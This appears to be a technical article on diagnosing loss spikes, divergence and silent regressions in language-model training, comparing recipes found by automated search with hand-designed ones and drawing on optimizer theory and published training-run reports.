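# Debugging training failures when the optimizer, schedule or data mixture was found by automated search

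## Training failures and the parts of a recipe that search now chooses

A training recipe is everything besides the hardware that determines how a neural network trains: its architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its weights, the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments, the mixture of data, the numerical precision and the code. In a hand-designed pipeline, people choose all of these parts based on theory, experiment or habit. Automated search now chooses some of them. It trains a model with each of many candidates and keeps whichever scores best, so the choice is based on a score rather than a stated principle.

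Training runs fail whether a person or a search chose the recipe. The loss jumps, or it climbs and stays high, or the run ends normally but the model is worse than it should be. Somebody then has to find the part of the recipe that caused the failure, and if a search chose that part, perhaps nobody can explain why it is there. How much does that matter for finding the cause?

### One training step

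A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model receives a batch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The learning-rate schedule controls how large the updates can be at each point in the run. The rate usually rises from near zero during a warmup and often decays later. The data mixture sets the shares of web text, code, mathematics and other kinds of data in the batches.

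Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, which remains a common optimizer for language models. In the form now usual, one step computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1} \right)$$

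$\theta$ is the list of all weights, $t$ is the step number, and $g_t$ is the gradient on the batch of step $t$, taken at the weights $\theta_{t-1}$. $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both between 0 and 1, set how slowly these averages change. Both averages start at zero, and $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ correct for this. $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. All operations apply to each weight separately.

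Because of the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, a weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about $\eta_t$ per step whatever their size, and a weight whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. The weight decay term is deliberately not divided. If the loss includes a penalty on large weights instead, the penalty's gradient is divided too, and weights with large past gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved weight decay outside the division and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification.

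The same value of $\lambda$ can produce very different amounts of weight decay, depending on how the update is written. In their original version, the base learning rate scales only the gradient term, so $\lambda = 0.1$ would remove a tenth of every weight at each step if the schedule applied no further scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form printed above, with 0.1 as a typical value. In that form the learning rate also multiplies $\lambda$, so a learning rate of 0.001 reduces the decay to a ten-thousandth of each weight per step.

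*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, provides a current example. The recipe for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, uses AdamW with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.073$, batches of about 34 million tokens, and a peak learning rate of $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ after 4,500 steps of warmup. Whenever the gradient norm (the gradient's length as a vector) exceeds 1.0, the code scales the gradient back to that length, a safeguard known as clipping. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the data mixture and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps to help the model adjust to the new data.

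### How runs fail

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss. It appears on the loss curve, and the gradient norm may jump as well. A Google guide for developers advises logging that norm before clipping, since outliers can cause instability in the middle of a run. Evaluation scores may not show the spike, because a narrow one can end within a few steps, and the *K2-Horizon* team, for example, usually kept a checkpoint for evaluation only every 5,000 steps. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same line, shows one narrow spike that the team left alone and a cluster of wide ones that led it to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

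Some spikes have a clear cause. *COPUS* (2026) describes a system that changes the batch size during training, and spikes appeared when the batch grew. The learning rate rose immediately with the batch size, but the average $v_t$ still reflected older gradients, so the steps were too large until it caught up. The spikes in large pretraining runs are harder to explain, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists their mechanism as an open problem.

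A divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover by itself. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) compares two 404-million-parameter models trained at different learning rates. Their loss curves nearly coincided for most of the run. Then the loss at the higher rate stopped falling and climbed steadily, while the norm of the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before they become probabilities, grew faster and faster. Divergence can also show in the weights. In the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss jumped and stayed high. Right afterward, the spread of one spectral measure collapsed across the feedforward weights but held steady across the attention weights. This change helps locate the damage but appears too late to warn of it.

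A silent regression is a fault that makes the trained model worse without stopping the run or visibly disturbing the loss curve. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released models. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. In one case, the loading code transposed a set of square matrices in gpt-oss-20b, which no check of their shapes could catch. The training loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell. In another, AdamW updated weights in a 16-bit number format at a very low learning rate. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

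For such faults, the engineer may have only an evaluation score, which arrives late and varies between runs even when nothing is wrong. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that runs of one fine-tuning recipe can fail because of the initial weights and data order alone. A low score therefore suggests a fault only if it falls below the noise band, the range of results across runs of the same recipe.

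A run with an unusual search-found optimizer can fail because of an ordinary bug, since many silent faults have nothing to do with the parts that a search is likely to choose. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models before training, reviewed a public set of 18 silent training errors and judged that no test of the model itself could catch 15 of them. Those 15 were in the training loop, the data loading, the distributed code or the compiler.

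### Four kinds of search and their records

Every search can leave a search record, which logs the candidates, their scores, the code changes and any written reasons. How much an engineer can learn from this record depends on the kind of search.

Search over programs treats an update rule as a short piece of code, varies the code and keeps the variants that train well. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) found the optimizer Lion this way. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the programs to a small language of optimizer parts, so that a compiler can reject invalid candidates before any training. Language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write candidates, train models of increasing size with them and review the results. The record includes each candidate, its compiled form, its measurements or error message, and the review. Candidates that win in proxy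 runs (small runs that stand in for a large one) can be brittle, so Li and colleagues used longer validation runs to choose their final optimizer.

Learned optimizers replace the formula with a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. Meta-training adjusts this network over many training tasks until the models it trains reach a low loss. Li and colleagues describe learned optimizers as hard to interpret, compute-intensive to train and sensitive to the choice of meta-training tasks. Meta-training leaves little record beyond the network's weights and the curve of its scores. There may be no list of rejected alternatives and no rule that a person could read.

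To find a data mixture by regression, a team trains many proxy runs with different shares of each source, fits a function that predicts the score from the shares, and picks the mixture with the best predicted score. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The method fits a separate predictor for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, to past trials over data sources, mixture ratios and training settings, then uses the predictions to choose which recipe to train next. Such a search leaves a table of recipes and scores, along with the fitted functions. An engineer can use these to estimate how the score would change with more code and less web text, but they don't explain why it would change, and predictions outside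 the range of the trials are guesses.

AI agents that edit training code have the most freedom. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents work on three small training tasks and made no choices for them during the search. An agent reads the results of earlier trials, writes down a hypothesis, edits the code and submits it to an evaluator that the agent can't edit. Of the 1,197 trials in the main runs, 45 brought an improvement and another 592 ran validly without one. On a small language-model task, the agents raised the benchmark score from 0.1618 to 0.2244. The log records each trial's hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the score, the status, the timing and the reason for any crash.

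### What an engineer may know about a component

Anyone who has a component's formula or code knows what it computes. The component's mechanism is an explanation of how it produces its effect, detailed enough to predict what happens when conditions change. Its selection reason is why it was chosen, which may be only its score in a search.

For the weight decay in AdamW, the computation, the mechanism and the reason for choosing it are all written down. The computation is the term $\lambda\theta_{t-1}$, the mechanism is given by the argument about the division, and the reason is that Loshchilov and Hutter wanted Adam to generalize as well as simpler methods. An engineer can immediately see what a short formula from a program search computes, but its mechanism may stay unknown until somebody works through the mathematics, and the reason it was selected may be a number in a log. With a learned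 optimizer, even the formula is unreadable in practice. The hypotheses of AI agents are stated reasons for a change, but the change can raise the score even when the stated reason is wrong.

Hand-designed pipelines have the same gaps, so they differ from searched ones in degree. AdamW's formula has been public since 2017, but Chen and colleagues were still working out in 2026 why it can make a run diverge late. The *K2-Horizon* team first aimed for a batch size of 67 million tokens, then halved it because the smaller batch lowered training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4% in tests on small models of three widths. Validation loss improved less and got slightly worse at one width. The team therefore chose the batch size based on proxy scores, much as an automated search would.

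### Whether a missing reason matters

One possible answer is that without the reasons behind a recipe, engineers lose their best guide to where to look. A recipe has far more settings than anyone can test one by one at full scale, and knowing why a part was included narrows the possibilities by identifying the conditions under which it should work. The second warmup in *K2-Horizon* is there because the data changed, so if the loss misbehaves at that step, the data change is the first thing to check. If a search had added the same warmup, engineers would have no such lead. Diagnosis is already slow. Wen and colleagues cite a production platform on which an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours to diagnose on average, and *L4* (2025), which studies failures of large runs, finds that only a small part of the log data helps. Li and colleagues come closest to this answer when they complain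 that unrestricted code search produces programs that are hard to audit, but they are discussing optimizer design and do not extend the complaint to failed runs.

One could object that engineers find faults by intervening and measuring, and hardly need to know the reasons for a design choice. Wen and colleagues do not argue for this general claim, but their debugging is good evidence for it. When a run of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines ran out of memory, the logs showed single requests for hundreds of gigabytes. They reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, then traced it in the code to an attention operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. The sizes they calculated for that operation matched all 16 logged requests exactly. They did not need to know why the designers had chosen this kind of attention. A removal experiment, which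 reruns training with one component taken out or reset to its default, works just as well on a part that nobody understands.

The method needs a reference to compare the code with. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no independent implementation to compare against, so the check on its layers was inconclusive. A formula found by search can serve as the reference because it defines what the code should compute. But comparing the code with the formula can only show that the code follows the recipe. If the recipe is wrong for a larger model or a longer run, the code still passes, and the engineer has to find the mechanism behind the failure or do a series of expensive reruns.

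Agent searches may also leave fuller records than people do, which would make the parts they find easier to trace. A human team may never write down its failed guesses, but the log from Ning and colleagues includes a hypothesis for every trial, including hundreds of unsuccessful ones. They claim that this makes the path to a recipe auditable, and they leave comparisons between humans and agents to future work. Liu and colleagues see open-ended agents less favourably, because these agents' choices stay implicit in the edits of individual trials. A log would be more useful if its hypotheses had been tested. *FARL* (2026), a system that designs reinforcement-learning setups automatically, takes a step towards this by pairing each diagnosis with a prediction of what a change will improve and then running a controlled comparison.

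No published study seems to have compared how long engineers take to diagnose failures in search-found pipelines and hand-designed ones. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from work on other questions.

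## What the logs of large hand-designed runs show about diagnosis

If engineers can seldom explain failures in recipes they designed themselves, then not knowing why a search chose a recipe hinders diagnosis less than it seems to. Technical reports on open models provide a rough baseline, because the engineers chose nearly every part of the recipe, usually knew why, and described what went wrong and what they did about it.

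### Measuring a spike

*K2-V2* trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 1.25 million steps and needed a definition of a spike that would work both early in the run, when the loss is falling fast, and late, when it is almost flat. *K2-Horizon* later applied the same definition to six models.

Let $y_t$ be the loss at step $t$. The calculation starts with the rolling median $m_t$ of the loss over a trailing window $W(t)$ that covers 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. Next comes the distance of each loss in the window from the rolling median at its own step. The median of these distances, $D_t$, measures how noisy the curve is at that point. The score $z_t$ then expresses how far the current loss lies above its baseline, in units of typical noise:

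$$D_t = \operatorname{med}\{\, |y_s - m_s| : s \in W(t) \,\}, \qquad z_t = \frac{1}{1.4826} \cdot \frac{y_t - m_t}{D_t}$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of a standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. Medians work well here because a spike hardly moves them, whereas it would inflate a mean and a standard deviation and could hide the next spike. Both teams flag a spike when $z_t$ exceeds 5. In *K2-Horizon*, the spike lasts until $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In one example from the largest model, the loss rose to 1.07 for a single step against a baseline of 0.89, which gave a score of about 15. Typical noise was therefore about 0.012, and a rise of about 0.06 would have been enough to flag a spike.

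The teams use this score to analyse a run afterwards, and a cruder monitor to intervene during training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the monitor runs every 30 minutes and checks the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it finds them, it rolls the run back to a checkpoint, which the code saves about every 250 steps. A single bad step can't trigger a rollback, and neither can a stretch that is slightly high but flat. A looser test over five steps only notifies the engineers. The thresholds are absolute loss values, so somebody has to reset them when the loss level shifts.

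### How often spikes occur, and when

When a run goes back to a checkpoint, the steps it had already taken after that checkpoint no longer contribute to the final model. *K2-Horizon* counts the spikes in these discarded steps as well. It also distinguishes a restart, which resumes from the latest checkpoint, from a rollback, which resumes from an earlier one. The 36-billion-parameter and 375-billion-parameter models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts.

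| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
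| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

Published loss curves probably make training look more stable than it is. In the first phase of the largest run, 184 of 267 spikes fell on discarded branches, so they don't appear in the final curve. Reports of this kind also tend to come from teams with a finished model to release, so runs that were abandoned entirely are mostly absent.

The counts also allow a comparison between the 3.7-billion and 36-billion models, though the team did not set it up for this purpose. Both models trained on the same batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but the smaller one had 226 spikes and the larger one had 33. Neither the data nor those settings can explain the gap, so the cause must be the architecture or chance, since each model was trained only once. The larger model has more layers, routes tokens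 to experts, computes its attention values differently and adds a gate to the attention output. The designers gave reasons for each of these choices, but the log can't show which of them, if any, led to fewer spikes.

The timing of the spikes is equally hard to interpret. In *K2-V2*, whose learning rate followed a cosine decay, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In *K2-Horizon*, only the smallest model had a decaying learning rate, and only its spikes cluster so strongly at the start. The team suggests that holding the learning rate at its peak makes spikes continue. The pattern is consistent with this, but the smallest model also had a different vocabulary and far less data. Training one model under both schedules would be a proper test.

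Similarly, rollbacks in the 375-billion run fell from 13.8 per 100,000 steps in the first phase to 4.6 in the second. The second phase began with new data, a second warmup and a reset of the optimizer's running averages. Any of these could have helped, and so could the model being further along in training. The team describes the later mid-training, on longer texts and mostly at lower learning rates, as more stable still. Its spikes were mostly marginal and its rollbacks shallow, but three rollbacks in 57,000 steps is about the same rate as in the second phase.

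### Early warning from the gradient

The *K2-Horizon* team used the gradient norm over the preceding steps to model the chance that a spike begins at a given step, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how many spikes it had recently had. Only the norm over the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike. For each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the norm was elevated in those steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The team warns that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike. Even if it isn't, ten steps is too little notice for a monitor that runs every half hour.

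This result doesn't carry over to every model. *IntFold* (2025), a report on a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, describes repeated loss spikes preceded by an exploding gradient norm. The gradients helped the team locate the problem in the network. Tracing the large gradients backwards led to an abnormally large internal representation, which one part of the network passed to another. The growth began in the later layers of one stack and moved to earlier layers as training went on. The team then skipped any training sample whose representation exceeded a magnitude of 40,000, and returned to an earlier checkpoint with fresh batches when the gradient norm crossed a threshold. They suspected that the architecture was the underlying cause, and adding normalization layers made the spikes much rarer, which supports that suspicion.

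### Rolling back without knowing the cause

Most spikes get no such investigation. The *K2-V2* team rolled back only for wide spikes, which it had seen sometimes hurt the model's performance on downstream tasks. The *K2-Horizon* team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint. For the 375-billion-parameter model, it went further back 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. In one case, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team resumed the run from about 2,000 steps before the spike, and it passed the same stretch without trouble, so the team did not need to find the cause.

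Rollbacks can still yield some evidence about causes. Near step 199,555, the loss of the same model jumped to about 18. The run resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. Going back to step 196,000 stopped these repeated spikes. If the order of the data stayed the same, the batches at that point could not have caused the spike on their own, and the state of the weights or the optimizer at step 199,500 must have contributed. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats in the monitor, so that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint.

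*MERT* (2023), a report on a music model with 330 million parameters, describes a training run in a 16-bit number format that crashed at around step 50,000. In that format, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and lowers the factor when numbers overflow. The run crashed when the factor reached its minimum. The team went back to step 40,000 and clipped gradients ten times more tightly, and training ran for another 40,000 steps before the same crash. The team mainly suspected the depth of the network, so it tried smaller initial weights and stronger connections that bypass each layer, but this made things worse, and the model collapsed at around step 20,000. Adding a scaling constant to the attention calculation eased the overflow and finally allowed more than 100,000 stable steps. Although the team had put the recipe together itself,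 it needed roughly three attempts to find a fix that worked.

A rollback requires only a saved state and a way to notice that the loss is too high. It therefore works equally well on a component that an automated search selected, and it is little evidence of how well a team understands its recipe. Controlled experiments would have to show whether skipping the suspect batches adds any benefit.

### Looking beneath the loss

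*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the StepFun team's report on a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters, describes how the team recorded signals from the optimizer and from individual experts throughout training. On 4,096 GPUs, this produced nearly 6 million messages per step. Combining them inside the training loop would have roughly doubled the time per step, so each GPU sent its measurements to a separate server, adding about a tenth of a second. The team says these measurements let it detect three faults early and locate them precisely.

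One fault lay in the optimizer, Muon, which uses repeated matrix multiplications to turn each weight matrix's update into one that stretches all directions about equally. The team had switched to a faster version of this procedure because it lowered the loss slightly. Occasionally the loss then spiked and never recovered. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the spike, which suggested a chance numerical error. (The spike at step 199,500 of the K2-Horizon run, by contrast, kept coming back.) Simulations showed that rounding errors in the bfloat16 number format could occasionally build up into extreme values. The team moved the procedure to float16, which has the same number of bits but finer precision, and the spikes did not recur. Because the spikes were rare, their absence is weaker evidence than a side-by-side rerun would be, but the simulations supported the proposed mechanism,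 and the team changed only the step they implicated.

Experts could also die while still receiving a normal number of tokens, so the usual routing statistics looked healthy even as the experts' outputs shrank towards zero and their weights stopped growing. The team attributes this to a missing scale factor between the experts that the router picks and one that processes every token, and to a rule that forced even load within very small groups of samples. It recommends tracking the size of each expert's outputs and weights directly.

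In the third fault, the outputs of one or two experts in the deepest layers grew explosively while the median expert's stayed normal. The team compared training with no limit, with a limit on the experts' weights, and with a limit on the activations inside each expert. The loss curves looked the same in all three cases, but without a limit the largest outputs in the last layer exploded. Limiting the weights only delayed this, while limiting the activations prevented it. A search that scored these variants by training loss would have had no basis for selecting the stable one. The problem was visible in the ratio of the largest expert output to the median, which someone had to think of measuring.

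The final run showed a single spike over more than 17 trillion tokens and *K2-Horizon* reports hundreds, but the two counts use different definitions of a spike. The StepFun team counted spikes that stand out on a plot of the loss before the last phase of learning-rate decay, while the K2-Horizon detector flags any brief rise above five times the typical noise. The two runs also used different optimizers and architectures, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the difference came from monitoring.

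### Diagnosis by elimination

With smaller models, it is also practical to vary the possible causes of a failure and observe the effects. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports doing this with MIST, a family of chemistry models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, after training runs failed to recover from jumps in loss. The runs used LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, because with Adam and AdamW the loss stopped improving at batches above 16,000 samples.

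The spikes appeared in both 32-bit and mixed precision, on three generations of GPU, with different ways of tokenizing molecules, and under several random orders of the data. The team couldn't trace them to any particular example. Starting with smaller weights did not help, and neither did adjusting the small constant that prevents division by zero in the normalization layers.

Stronger weight decay delayed the spikes, and smaller batches brought them on earlier. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and left a higher final loss. Models with fewer than ten layers had no spikes, and deeper models seemed more prone to them.

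The team stabilised training by lowering $\beta_2$, so that the optimizer's average of squared gradients gave less weight to old gradients, and by moving normalization to before each block of the network. Experiments with and without these changes indicated that both were important for stability.

These sweeps make a hardware fault, coarse rounding or a few bad examples unlikely, and suggest looking at how the optimizer behaves in a deep network. They don't identify a mechanism. The team hypothesizes that the weight matrices in the middle of the network degrade. The collapse it measured in the feedforward weights fits this hypothesis, but came after the spike. Varying one setting at a time can also miss causes that act only in combination. Like a removal experiment, the method did not require knowing why the team chose LAMB, the depth or the initial weights. However, it required many reruns,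 which few teams could carry out with a model of 375 billion parameters.

Lessons from one model can be wrong for another. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) describes short runs of 20,000 steps with AdamW. Spikes increased with model size and learning rate, and a lower $\beta_2$ reduced them, which agrees with MIST. Lowering $\beta_2$ too far slowed training. But spikes also increased with batch size, whereas in MIST the smaller batches failed sooner. The comparison is inexact because the optimizers differ, and one result is about how often spikes occurred while the other is about how soon runs failed. Even so, an engineer who reduced the batch size because of the vision-language result could have made the MIST runs fail earlier.

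### A silent regression: SmolLM3

The cases so far all began with an alarming number, but some faults don't produce one, and some alarming numbers turn out to be harmless. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning dropped by about 28 percentage points and scores on a mathematics test by about 15, with no spike in the loss. At the next checkpoint the team evaluated, both scores had risen above their earlier levels. The report gives no cause.

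In the *K2-V2* team's tests on a model with 257 million parameters, letting the learning rate decay to zero worked better. In the full run, however, the loss and the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team suspected, but did not confirm, that the updates had become too small for the number format, similar to the 16-bit fault that Wen and colleagues measured directly. It held the rate at 1% of its peak from then on.

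Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a case where the team did find the cause of a training problem. The company was training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 384 GPUs and planned to use 11 trillion tokens. Before starting this run, it had tested each change to the architecture and data against its previous model, SmolLM2, in short runs of the full-size model on up to 100 billion tokens.

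Training speed dropped within hours of the first launch. The team listed what differed from the test runs: the dataset size, the number of planned steps, and possibly the state of the hardware. Moving the data to local disks fixed one slowdown but left another. The remaining drops also appeared on each machine the team tested alone, which ruled out a hardware fault. They shrank when the team cut the planned steps from about 3 million to 32,000, which pointed to the data loader. It was building an index that grew with the number of steps. A replacement loader fixed the speed but made the loss noisier. An engineer remembered an old shuffling bug, which led the team to the cause. The new loader read long documents in sequence, so one poor file could fill a whole batch.

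After the relaunch, training looked healthy for two days, with the loss falling smoothly and benchmark scores rising. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the checkpoints with those of SmolLM2 at the same stage and found that SmolLM2 was ahead, even though it had only 1.7 billion parameters and an older data mixture. Without that comparison, nothing in the logs would have looked wrong.

The team had already tested every change in architecture and data, so it turned to the training framework, where only a few differences from SmolLM2 remained untested. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. SmolLM2 had not needed it because the model fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 had to be split across two.

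To test this suspicion, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM3 recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had consistently higher loss and lower scores. Comparing the weights showed that every GPU in a group used the same random seed, so the pieces of each matrix started out correlated. After the team gave each GPU its own seed, the two versions matched. The team also trained new 3-billion-parameter models with the old and new recipes, and the models now ranked as expected. It then restarted the main run from the beginning, discarding about a trillion tokens of training.

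The diagnosis is convincing because the team reproduced the fault in a small run, located it in the code, and fixed it by changing only that code. The bug had gone unnoticed in the earlier 3-billion-parameter test runs because a comparison can't reveal a fault that both sides share. Those runs had also used tensor parallelism, so every run had the bug and the results seemed reasonable.

The team narrowed down the cause using a list of components it had already tested at full size, and relied little on the reasons behind SmolLM3's architecture or data mixture. A component found by automated search could have been on that list too, provided that somebody had trained a model with and without it. If a search had changed a dozen components at once and scored only the combined result, all twelve would still have been possible causes when the model fell behind.

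## Controlled experiments on what causes loss spikes

An engineer can rarely tell from a production log what caused a spike, because a large run happens only once. With small models, researchers can reproduce the same failure many times and change one thing at a time. Most of these experiments concern Adam and AdamW.

### Triggers and underlying instability

Teams that roll back after a spike sometimes also skip the batches around it, assuming that bad data caused the spike. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, mostly with AdamW, at learning rates high enough to cause spikes at each size.

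In a 162-million-parameter model, a few tokens accounted for most of each loss spike. At the peak of one spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". Its loss on that token was 610, which means it gave the correct ending a probability of about $e^{-610}$. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss dropped to 12.7. Masking the roughly 0.2% of tokens with outlying losses removed the major spikes but left the model with a higher training loss.

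Skipping whole batches delayed the spikes by only a small number of steps. The code skipped any batch whose loss differed from that of the previous 1,000 steps by more than seven standard deviations, and restored one of the optimizer's last two states.

So the batch was only a trigger. The underlying instability was in the weights or the optimizer's averages, and it remained after the code skipped the batch. The repeated spikes after step 199,500 of the K2-Horizon run are consistent with this. Changing the architecture did help. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models with matching seeds, and every model without learnable scale factors in its normalization layers spiked, while every model with them trained smoothly. Finding the batch explains why the loss jumped at that step and not a little later, but an engineer still has to find out what made the model vulnerable.

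### How Adam's own average can cause a spike

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced one such vulnerability to $v_t$, the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale its steps. Spikes occur with Adam even on a simple quadratic loss, where the curvature never changes. They therefore can't all be explained by an earlier hypothesis, that spikes occur because the loss landscape curves more sharply as the loss falls.

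For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, the gradient is $h\theta$, where $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

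Adam divides the gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so the stability limit of $2/\eta$ applies to $h/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ instead of the curvature $h$. This ratio can exceed the limit just because $\hat v_t$ shrinks. Momentum raises the limit by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 19 at the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. With $h = 1$, Adam should become unstable when $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ reaches $2 \times 19 = 38$. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the spikes began at about this value regardless of the learning rate.

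In a network, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H_t$. Bai and colleagues combine it with the effects of momentum and division to get a "preconditioned" Hessian, then measure its curvature along the current gradient $g_t$:

$$\hat H_t = \frac{1}{1-\beta_1^t}\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right) H_t, \qquad \lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g_t^\top \hat H_t\, g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}$$

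They expect the loss to rise when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ exceeds $2/\eta$. For plain gradient descent, a version of this rule that averages the curvature over the whole step is exact. For Adam it is an approximation that they checked by experiment. A spike then develops as follows:

1. The loss falls steadily, and the gradients in some layers become small.
2. These gradients add almost nothing to $v_t$, which shrinks by a factor of about $\beta_2$ per step. Dividing by its square root pushes the preconditioned curvature up.
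3. The largest curvature passes $2/\eta$. The loss may keep falling for a while, because most directions are still stable. As the gradient turns towards the unstable direction, $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ passes $2/\eta$ too and the loss rises. The gradients are now growing, but $v_t$ takes in only a fraction $1-\beta_2$ of each new square and keeps shrinking.
4. The gradients become large enough to dominate $v_t$, which rises quickly and shortens the steps.
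5. The curvature drops below the limit and the loss falls again.

The size of the lag depends on $\beta_2$. Suppose a gradient arrives that is 10 times $\sqrt{v}$. Ignoring momentum, the new average is $\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) \cdot 100v$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ grows by a factor of 0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099, and the scaled gradient is $10/\sqrt{1.099}$, or about 9.5. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ grows by a factor of 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, and the scaled gradient is about 4.1. If the gradients stay at the new size, the scaled gradient takes 278 steps to fall below 2 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 6 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

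The same lag appeared in a run on the quadratic loss with $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but $v_t$ kept shrinking until step 845. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v_t$ followed the gradient closely, and the run settled into oscillations without a large spike.

Bai and colleagues next trained a two-layer network. The largest curvature crossed the limit at step 179, but the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed it. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at that moment prevented the spike. This supports the theory, because a larger $\epsilon$ limits how much a small $v_t$ can inflate the step.

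A Transformer with eight layers and about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 synthetic reasoning sequences, had seven loss spikes. Before each spike, $v_t$ in the embeddings and in part of the attention layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This almost equals $\beta_2$, which was 0.999, so new gradients were contributing almost nothing to it. Random batches made the curvature noisy, so the team used the lowest value of $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ over three consecutive steps, which matched all seven spikes. However, those three steps include the next step, so a monitor would get the signal one step late. Retraining with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ reduced the spiking.

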